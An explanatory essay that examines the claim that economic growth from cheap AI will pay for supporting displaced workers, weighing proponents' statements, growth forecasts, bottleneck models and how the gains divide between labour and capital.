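# Paying for AI job displacement out of AI growth: the argument and its assumptions

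## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The growth argument is the claim that economic growth from cheap, widely used artificial intelligence (AI) will provide the means to support the people whose jobs AI takes. The heads of several leading AI companies have made it in some form, as have some economists and investors. In 2026 it reached American politics. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, described a week in June when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a goal of sharing AI's gains widely. That same week, Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, argued that government should promise support to people AI harms financially, and President Donald Trump told reporters he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public.

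The argument uses several economic terms. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and growth is the yearly rise in GDP after adjusting for inflation. GDP is also roughly the country's total income, because what buyers pay for output becomes someone's income. Economists divide that income into the labour share, which goes to workers as pay, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as companies, buildings and machines. They usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

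Job displacement is the loss of a job, or of the demand for a whole occupation, because machines now do the work. Governments can respond with transition support, which is temporary help for people between jobs. This includes unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the pay cut when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. Governments can also provide lasting income support, which replaces wages for people who may not work again. The best-known form is universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. To fund any of this, a government can draw on a tax base, which is the income, spending or property it taxes, or own assets through a public wealth fund whose returns go to citizens or to the budget.

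### From a larger economy to a displaced worker

The economist Alex Tabarrok reduces the argument to one multiplication in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). Workers' total earnings equal GDP times the labour share. Suppose that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 5%, then after ten years the economy would be about 34% larger than without AI (1.05¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). The labour share could then fall to about 45% (0.60 ÷ 1.34) before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. At 10% growth, the economy would be more than twice as large after ten years as without AI, and the break-even labour share would be 28%.

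Economists at Anthropic found a similar pattern using a much more detailed model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. In the most extreme one, GDP ends about a third higher than without AI, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, emphasised this result because the two changes almost cancel out, so total labour income barely moves. Where labour income does fall, he added, "growth makes compensation affordable". But total labour income can hold steady while nearly all of the extra income goes to capital. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported that income shifts from workers towards investors in all three scenarios.

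Tabarrok is open about the other limit of his sum, which is that it covers workers as a group. Particular occupations could still suffer badly. Getting from the group total to money in the hands of one laid-off accountant takes several more steps, and the growth argument depends on all of them. Written out, it rests on six assumptions:

1. Growth is large, and it comes in time. If growth stays at 2%, any fall in the labour share is simply a loss for workers. Timing matters too, since people need an income in the year they lose one. The output of 2036 cannot pay a mortgage in 2028 unless somebody lends against it.

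2. The gains go where someone can claim them. Growth can reach people as pay, as profit, as higher share prices or as cheaper goods. Economists use the term consumer surplus for the value buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay. If AI makes legal advice nearly free, much of the benefit takes that form. The benefit is real, but no tax office can collect it and nobody can pay rent with it.

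3. The gains are large enough to cover the losses. Economists know this as the compensation test, or Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could repay the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do.

4. The state can collect the gains. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that advanced economies raise most of their revenue from labour income, with taxes on consumption in a supporting role. AI that replaces workers could therefore shrink the tax base just when the need for redistribution peaks.

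5. Support restores what people lose. A cheque can replace a wage. Whether it can replace the standing, routine and sense of use that came with the job is a separate matter.

6. Governments choose to pay. A change that passes the compensation test leaves the losers with nothing until somebody acts. Only when the payment goes through can the change become what economists call a Pareto improvement, one that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

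Anton Korinek, who now leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, made the last point years ago with Joseph Stiglitz. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, they wrote that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they only say that progress can make everybody better off, without also saying how.

Faster growth does not help equally with all six. It makes the losses easier to cover, but it may make the timing harder, because the speed at which firms adopt AI drives both the growth and the layoffs. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) described both effects. In Anthropic's extreme case, GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace, which could bring in a great deal of tax revenue for displaced workers, but the rapid adoption would also be more disruptive. Growth also does not by itself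 lead a legislature to act.

### Enough, needed first, or merely helpful

People who make the growth argument often shift between three claims of very different strength. One is that once the economy is growing fast, displaced workers will be all right without special help. Another, the precondition claim, is that a society cannot properly support displaced workers until AI has made it richer. The weakest is that growth helps by making support cheaper relative to national income and perhaps easier to agree on.

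Different evidence bears on each claim. If a country grew rich while its displaced workers stayed poor, that would count heavily against the claim that growth is enough. If a country supported its displaced workers well through a slump, that would count against the claim that growth must come first. The claim that growth helps could still be true in both cases, since it describes only a tendency. The practical advice also differs. Someone who believes growth must come first has a reason to speed up AI and leave welfare legislation for later, while someone who thinks growth merely helps has no reason to delay the legislation.

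The precondition claim is most plausible for a UBI large enough to live on, which would cost a lot in any economy. It is much less plausible for wage insurance or training grants, which Anthropic recommends even in its mildest unemployment scenario.

Two cases that proponents cite are hard to reconcile with the claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has cited Franklin Roosevelt's safety net as proof of how fast policy can move, but Roosevelt enacted it during the Great Depression. Tabarrok notes that American unemployment benefits reached roughly 2.5% of GDP in 2020, during a contraction. A defender could reply that the United States was already a rich country both times. That is a fair answer, but it makes the claim depend on how wealthy a society is, and the United States is wealthier now than it was either time.

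### What the proponents have written

Most of the people quoted here have a financial stake in AI. Altman runs OpenAI, and Amodei runs Anthropic, which employs Korinek and his co-authors. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* that Khosla, an investor, put money into OpenAI early. Elon Musk would profit if his Optimus robots took over human work, as Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* noted with some sarcasm. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture-capital firm. Critics have read the companies' proposals with these interests in mind. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation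 and Chinese competition. Another critic, quoted in Fortune (2026), described OpenAI as "the most interested party" in the debate but thought its paper deserved serious attention anyway. That seems the right way to treat all of these texts, since they contain more concessions than a sales pitch would need.

Altman's version of the argument is mainly that AI growth would make redistribution politically possible. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that software that can think would do more and more of people's work and shift power from workers to owners, leaving most people worse off unless policy changed. He proposed taxing companies and land to give every adult a stake in both. The idea was old, he wrote, but AI would make it "newly feasible" because there would be much more wealth to share. The full tax rates would apply only once GDP had risen by 50% from the day the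 law passed.

Altman's reasons for this were political, although it looks like a precondition written into a statute. He thought a gradual start would soften the shock and get people used to the scheme. He also estimated the yearly payment and expected it to be worth having even if AI did not speed up growth. His plan therefore relied on growth to win consent at least as much as to raise the money. Elsewhere in the essay, he argued that democracies without growth become antagonistic, as people try to vote money away from one another.

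By June 2025 the promise was broader and vaguer. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but expected the world to be "getting so much richer so quickly" that it could seriously "entertain" policies it never could before. He did not say which ones. He expected a new social contract to develop gradually over decades and people to find new things to do. Entertaining a policy falls short of adopting it, so the passage does not claim that growth is enough.

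Khosla goes further in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, a Khosla Ventures essay he wrote around the time of the 2024 American election. He concedes that UBI may look impractical today but expects that constraint to fade. He thinks raising annual growth from 2% to 5% would pay for "transition funds" like the oil funds of countries such as Norway, and that fifty years of 5% growth would bring GDP per person to about $1 million. At least for UBI, this is nearly a pure version of the precondition claim.

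Khosla also predicts that abundance will itself make people more generous and more willing to redistribute. This is one of the few attempts by any proponent to explain why governments would choose to pay. His only argument for the prediction is that sharing would make society better and safer for everyone. In 2021 Altman gave a different reason, that politicians who took up his fund early would become very popular.

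In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei concentrates on public revenue. He starts from the usual premise of economic policy, that growth is fragile and any reduction in inequality has to be weighed against the drag from higher taxes or deficits. He argues that powerful AI may overturn that premise by making growth fast and robust, while also displacing more workers, and for longer, than earlier technologies did. He fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality" setting. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he expects a significant fraction of the workforce to need long-term income support, and he suggests paying for it with taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He states the growth argument most directly when he writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity."

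Much depends on the word "should". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced a policy framework alongside the essay. The framework is more guarded than the essay. It warns that unprecedented unemployment would require new sources of tax revenue, and cites research on scenarios in which output doubles and wages collapse. Amodei and Anthropic both largely assume growth and treat sharing it as the hard part. Neither thinks money would be enough. Amodei calls people's need for meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than their need for income, and doubts that policy can address it directly.

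Musk's version of the argument leaves out taxes. In a post on 17 April 2026, he called for a "universal high income" paid through federal cheques. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*, he said the payments would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase output by far more than the money supply grew. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* explained the reasoning: new money raises prices when the quantity of goods stays the same, but here the quantity would grow faster than the money supply.

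If that were right, a government would not need to find the winners and tax them. But the extra goods would have to arrive no later than the cheques, so this argument depends on timing even more than Amodei's does. Robots also can't increase the supply of everything people buy. The supply of land is fixed, as Altman observed in 2021. He also noted that housing, healthcare and higher education had become more expensive in America while electronics became cheaper, and warned that redistribution alone would fail if those costs kept soaring.

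Despite their differences, none of these men expects the gains to reach displaced workers unaided. OpenAI is the most explicit about this. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) opens by warning that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". In a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the company wrote that earlier technological transitions eventually made societies richer, but "required proactive political choices" before growth turned into wider opportunity and security. Its examples are the Progressive Era and the New Deal. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and heavier taxes on capital, though The Decoder noted that it left open how to finance the fund.

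Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed accelerating the economy and spreading the gains widely as one of OpenAI's three main goals. They warned that broad access to AI would not come about automatically. Altman had been blunter in March, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. He told an infrastructure conference that AI was upsetting the balance of power between labour and capital, and said, "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

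At the same conference, Altman said measured GDP might plummet in a world of permanently falling prices, which fits poorly with Amodei's tax base. Khosla likewise thinks GDP could shrink while people consume more and live better. If they are right, much of the gain from AI will be consumer surplus, whereas taxes fall on money that changes hands. Lower prices would soften the problem, because a government's revenue would buy more. But the proponents disagree on whether the amount of money changing hands will grow.

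### The rival optimists

Another group of optimists thinks that large transfers will be unnecessary, because growth will create enough new jobs. a16z argues this most combatively in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, where it accuses pessimists of the "lump-of-labour" fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work to do is fixed. The firm argues that cheaper thinking lowers costs and leads to new products and more demand, and so to more work for people. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017, and the rest found other jobs. The firm accepts that some roles will vanish and the transition will hurt some people, and its main remedy is retraining.

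Both views are optimistic about growth but differ on how people receive the gains. In a16z's account workers receive them through wages, so nobody has to redistribute them, whereas in the growth argument they reach people who may have no wage. Tabarrok's position is between the two. His preferred scenario has growth of 4.1% and a labour share of 51.4% after ten years, which leaves both workers and owners better off without a transfer because automation creates new tasks for humans. Musk alternates between the two views. After a White House meeting in September 2026 he again forecast a universal high income, yet *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported him saying that jobs would evolve rather than disappear, and *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone* (Hilotin, 2026) reported that he expected more demand for human labour. If he is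 right about jobs, it is unclear why the payments would need to be so large.

Some of a16z's evidence is good. The firm cites a US Census Bureau working paper in which only about 5% of AI-using firms reported any effect on headcount, split about evenly between increases and decreases. It also cites an April 2026 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab, which found the labour market largely stable. But both findings concern the early effects of AI, so they cannot settle what more capable systems will do.

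a16z's historical cases support its argument less than they seem to. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000. a16z stresses that average weekly earnings in the trade rose from 87% to 99% of the overall average by 2025, but that figure covers only the agents who stayed. The firm infers from a steady national employment rate that those who left found other work, but that rate doesn't show what the new work paid.

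Khosla shares a16z's enthusiasm for rapid deployment but rejects its conclusion about jobs. He expects AI to be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs within 25 years. He writes that farming's share of the American labour force took three generations to fall from more than 40% in 1900 to 4% in 1970, and he expects AI to move much faster. He also doubts that retraining will help much once machines surpass human abilities instead of adding to them. Displaced workers mostly need help getting to their next job if a16z is right, but many of them will need an income without a job if Khosla is.

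## How much growth could cheap AI bring, and would it arrive before the job losses?

Cheaper AI raises output by freeing people and equipment for other work. If an insurer needs half as many hours to settle a claim, it can settle more claims with the same staff, or some of the staff can do other work that customers will pay for. Dismissing clerks cuts the insurer's costs immediately, but GDP rises only when the clerks, or the money the firm no longer spends on them, are used to produce something new.

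Economists often estimate the size of the gain with a rule that follows from a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Cutting the cost of a task raises productivity in proportion to that task's share of total costs. If AI cut costs by 30% on tasks that make up a tenth of the total, productivity would rise by about 3%.

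### Putting numbers into the formula

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI could raise productivity over ten years in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first released as a working paper in 2024. He took an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks and assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which leaves under 5% of all tasks. Early experiments with call-centre staff and writers suggested a labour saving of about 27%. Labour made up 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving per task was about 15%. Multiplying the share of tasks by the saving per task gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

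Those inputs now look low. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, with either no AI or one of thirteen models. Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and each further year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali projected that after five more years of this trend, workers with AI would be 175% more productive than workers without it. Using 175% in Acemoglu's formula and leaving out the 23% filter, he calculated a gain of about 20% over the decade.

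That result is too high because the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 175% more productive needs about 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. The table uses 64%. Its last row also doubles the share of tasks, because the 19.9% estimate dates from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long jobs on their own.

| Inputs | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those worth automating | Labour saved | Labour's share of cost | Gain over ten years |
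|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Larger saving | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |
| Larger saving, all affected tasks worth automating | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 7.3% |
| The same, with twice as many tasks | 39.8% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 14.5% |

The figure in the last row is twenty times Acemoglu's result, yet it adds only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. Tabarrok's and Khosla's calculations used growth of 5% instead of 2%. To reach 5% with a 64% saving, AI would have to reach more than nine-tenths of all tasks (0.34 ÷ (0.64 × 0.57) ≈ 0.93).

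The true gain could be larger than the formula's estimate, because the formula leaves out new products and any speed-up in research. It could also be smaller, because the formula works best for small changes and doesn't account for what happens when some tasks become almost free while the rest stay as slow as before.

### Why the slow tasks matter

Merali's experiment contained a small example of that problem, because the human step limited quality on analytical tasks. The best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7, but people using those same models scored about 4.3, no better than people using much weaker ones.

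Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the general case in 2019. Production needs many different tasks, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the slow tasks bottlenecks or weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, put numbers on the idea. Suppose AI performs a set of tasks, worth a share *s* of GDP, at unlimited speed and no cost. GDP then rises by the factor

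(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily producers can use more of one task to make up for less of another. At zero they cannot do so at all. At 1 the formula breaks down and the gain becomes infinite.

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the country just 2% richer. Unlimited AI for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by a little under 20% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value. But the gain depends heavily on σ, rising to 50% at 0.5 and nearly 240% at 0.75.

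The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever the displaced workers do next. If they all moved into the remaining work, were just as productive there and had the equipment they needed, the output of that work could grow by half. GDP would then rise by nearly 80% instead of 20%. On this arithmetic, most of the growth from automating office work comes from re-employing the office workers, so there would be much less growth to pay for their support if they never worked again.

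History gives some support to the cautious view. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as observing that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Growth might have faded without all those inventions, though, so its steadiness doesn't show that they had no effect.

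### If AI also does the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones argued that growth could escape the bottleneck and become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research. Explosive growth means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. New ideas now depend on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. If machines could do research, more output would fund more machines, which would produce more ideas, and those ideas would improve both output and the machines.

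Jones and Tonetti simulated this loop. In their first version, machines across the economy keep improving at their historical rate relative to workers. Growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the second version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. No economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being usable at that point.

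A single number, Φ, measures the strength of the loop. When Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. When Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. The historical version has a Φ of 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year, though the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. In the computer version, Φ is about 2.

Both simulations rely on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated since 1950. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, their lower bound for how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast simulation also begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, a rate the American economy has not sustained since. Such growth could still start later, and Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes.

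Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a literature review, describes a model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. It also cites Benjamin Jones's warning that research has bottlenecks of its own, since even a laboratory with unlimited hypotheses has to wait for its experiments.

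Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, the necessary tasks that still need people. Resolving it depends on how many weak links remain and how quickly that number falls, so AI's record on any single task cannot settle it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

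One difficulty for the growth argument is that the bottlenecks that slow growth also keep people in work. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of full automation, growth explodes just as the capital share reaches 100%. The growth most able to pay for lasting income support therefore comes when the need for it is greatest. In milder cases, more people keep their jobs but there is less income to share.

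### What forecasters expect

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to add very little to growth. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, the agency assumes AI will raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. That would make the economy about 1% larger by the end of the period. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects total growth averaging 1.8% a year from 2027, partly because the labour force will grow slowly. Quartz quoted the agency's explanation for the small AI effect, which is that firms take years to build such technologies into their work. But CBO refers to AI applications "currently in production", so its estimate probably allows little for better ones. Columbia Gorge News reported that Douglas Elmendorf, a former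 CBO director, would assume a bigger boost, though he doubted that anybody could know the right number.

The broadest survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents predicted growth under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost.

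The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s. The AI specialists expected 5.3% by the late 2040s. The economists' typical low and high forecasts for the 2040s were 1% and 7%. The experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would exist. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, so 14% may be too low, but a higher probability alone would not change the growth forecasts within the scenario.

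Karger and colleagues also reviewed estimates that fall between CBO's and those of explosive growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3. Some rows in the table below give AI's contribution alone and others give the growth of the whole economy, so the figures are not directly comparable.

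| Forecast | Growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI adds 0.07 points for ten years | Under 5% of tasks are worth automating |
| AEI, reporting CBO | AI adds 0.1 points to 2036 | Firms adopt AI gradually |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 points | Sectors that use little AI hold back the total |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI adds 0.5 to 1.3 points | More tasks are worth automating; gains fade unless AI produces ideas |
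| Karger and colleagues, economists' overall median | 2.5% in total | AI improves a good deal but spreads slowly |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid scenario | 3.3% in total, later 3.5% | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer version | Nearly 10% by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Automation comes much earlier |

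Most of these forecasts are below the 5% growth in Khosla's essay, even when they allow for very capable AI. The exceptions depend on machines taking over nearly every task, including research.

### Automation that barely pays

Even if AI adds little to growth, it could displace many workers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for machines just good enough to replace workers but not good enough to save much. Suppose a firm pays staff $100 to handle a batch of customer calls, and AI can do it for $95. The firm has a reason to switch, but the staff would lose $100 in pay while the economy gained only $5. If AI did the work for $5, the same jobs would be lost, but the $95 saved could lower prices or pay for new activity elsewhere.

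Jones and Tonetti's model gives a reason to expect the saving to be small at first. When machines improve gradually, firms replace a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain builds up later because the machine keeps improving, whereas the worker would not have. In practice, many firms will wait until AI is clearly cheaper, which makes the initial saving larger.

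AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that workers as a group should want AI to far outperform them at whatever it takes over. The better AI is at that work, the further prices fall, and the more of people's spending moves to things that still need human labour. For example, combine harvesters have helped bring the price of corn down to about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, where people still do much of the work. Machines eliminated most American farm jobs, yet real income per worker is now about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century.

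This answers the worry about so-so automation, as long as enough human work remains and displaced workers can do it. The article accepts both conditions. It says that a new job may be worse than the old one, that rapid displacement can overwhelm communities, and that under full automation almost all income would go to the owners of machines. Better AI would enlarge the surplus, but the clerk who handled the calls would still be out of a job.

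Evidence from programming, where firms have adopted AI heavily, is mixed on whether current AI is so-so or much better than that. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A company that counts lines of code could conclude that it needs far fewer programmers, even though its output of finished products has grown much less. The weak links may be reviewing the code or deciding what to build. Some of the extra code may also have improved existing products, which a count of releases would miss.

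### Cheaper AI and larger AI bills

Stanford University's AI Index (2025) found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Total spending on AI has risen over the same period of falling prices. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reported that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

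The two trends are compatible. If the price falls by 90% while use rises twentyfold, the total bill doubles. Customers also move to newer and more expensive models, and an agent that works for hours uses far more computation than a chatbot answering a question. The price of completing a task, which is the price that belongs in the task formula, can therefore fall much less than the price per unit, even when the price per unit collapses.

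Further price cuts also bring diminishing returns. Once AI does a $100 task for $10, making it free saves only another $10. From then on, large gains have to come from tasks that AI could not do before.

The investment figure shows a construction boom. Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone later uses them productively, and the surplus that the growth argument relies on has to come afterwards. The figure also includes imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. AI Frontiers expects AI spending to end up as a small share of the economy, as computer spending did. Business investment in computer equipment and software is at most about 4% of GDP. For now AI spending is rising, so the savings from AI first have to cover it.

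### Which comes first

Neither the growth nor the job losses stood out in national statistics at the end of 2025. Karger and colleagues put total factor productivity growth over the previous five years at about 1% a year, and GDP growth at 2.4%. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.4% in December 2025, barely higher than in February. Private employers added only 25,000 jobs a month in 2025, down from 85,000 in 2024, but the White House attributes this to lower immigration and a continued fall in job vacancies. The Congressional Budget Office expected unemployment to reach 4.6% in 2026 and then decline.

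Young workers may be the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Older workers in those occupations saw little effect. Early displacement might look like this, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. But Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark that bore little relation to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something other than AI may explain at least part of the decline.

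Economists in the Karger survey most often explained their low growth forecasts by slow adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Slow adoption would also delay many of the job losses, but those losses could still come before the growth. A company can freeze hiring almost immediately, while reorganising its work around AI and finding new uses for the money it saves may take years. During the British Industrial Revolution, wages lagged behind output for decades.

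In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar warns of a "messy middle", in which slow adjustment causes disruption even if the long run turns out well. He was one of 16 economists whom *The Wall Street Journal* asked about AI. All of those who answered expected it to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a net gain. Chandar was among the five, mainly because he thinks that in the long run people will be rich enough to work less.

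If AI advances rapidly, the economists in the Karger survey expected 59.3% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2030, compared with 61% in their overall forecast. They also expected annual growth of 3.3% instead of 2.5%, which would make the economy about 4% larger after five years. These forecasts suggest that the extra output and the departures from the workforce would arrive at roughly the same time. But they are separate medians for a scenario that most respondents thought unlikely, and they do not show how many of the departures would be voluntary.

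The faster the economy grows, the less it matters whether the job losses come first. One year of growth at 5% instead of 2% adds about 3% of GDP, which is more than the US spent on unemployment benefits in 2020 (roughly 2.5% of GDP). A year of the AI boost that CBO projects would add 0.1%.

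## Who receives the gains from cheap AI?

Growth reaches people through pay, profits and prices, so gains of the same size can go to very different people. Suppose an insurer spends $5 of staff time settling a small claim, and AI cuts the total cost to $4, including the AI company's fee, so that someone could be $1 better off.

An insurer that saves a dollar by using AI to handle claims can keep its premiums unchanged if it has few rivals, and the dollar becomes profit for its shareholders. If many insurers buy the same AI, they will undercut one another until policyholders receive the dollar through lower premiums. The remaining claims staff may get part of it as higher pay if they have skills that the AI lacks and few other people have. The AI company could take some by raising its fee, unless the insurer can switch to a competitor. When chips, electricity or sites for data centres are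 scarce, their owners can charge the AI company more.

The gains from cheap AI tend to go to whoever controls something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Workers who use AI are often not in that position for long. The consultants and analysts in Merali's study earned far more per minute with AI. But a translator who doubles her output earns twice as much only while the price per page holds. Once every translator has the same tools, the price might fall by 60%, and she would earn 20% less than before for the same hours.

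### How the labour share falls

What happens to workers as a group depends on how easily machines can replace them. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. It is the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. (The elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's formula was between different tasks.)

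When the elasticity is below 1, machines are of little use without people to work with them. Adding more machines then makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable, so the labour share rises. Above 1, extra machines stay useful without extra workers, and the labour share falls. In the standard model,

capital income ÷ labour income = starting ratio × (growth in capital per worker)^((σ − 1) / σ)

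where σ is the elasticity and growth is a multiple, such as 2 for a doubling. The table starts with 60% of income going to workers and leaves technology otherwise unchanged.

| Elasticity | Labour share if capital per worker doubles | Labour share if it rises tenfold | Pay per worker if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 94% | Up 144% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | Up 151% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% | Up 86% |

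Pay rises in every row of the table, even where the labour share falls by nearly half. But the table only shows what happens when more machines of the existing kind are added. New technology can also take over tasks that people used to do, which can reduce pay. If automation raises output by 5% while cutting the labour share from 60% to 50%, total pay drops by 12.5%.

### If machines can do everything

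In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has historically been below 1 and that advanced AI and robotics will eventually push it above 1. To support the historical claim, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also observe that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input.

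Their prediction follows from removing that scarcity. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, but a robot that needs no worker is useful however many others there are. Owners could keep adding robots without greatly reducing the return on them, and the capital share would rise towards 100%. Trammell and Patel give no date for this and do not claim that wages must fall, since people might still work, possibly for very high pay, while earning a negligible fraction of total income.

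Nearly all of the income would then go to the people who own the capital. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares owned by households, and the poorer half hold 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many of the newest AI companies are private, which keeps most small investors out. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, typically the family home, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or running robots.

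They illustrate the effect with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth earned the same return and wages became negligible, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality. They expect income inequality to rise even higher, because the wealthy tend to save more and earn higher returns.

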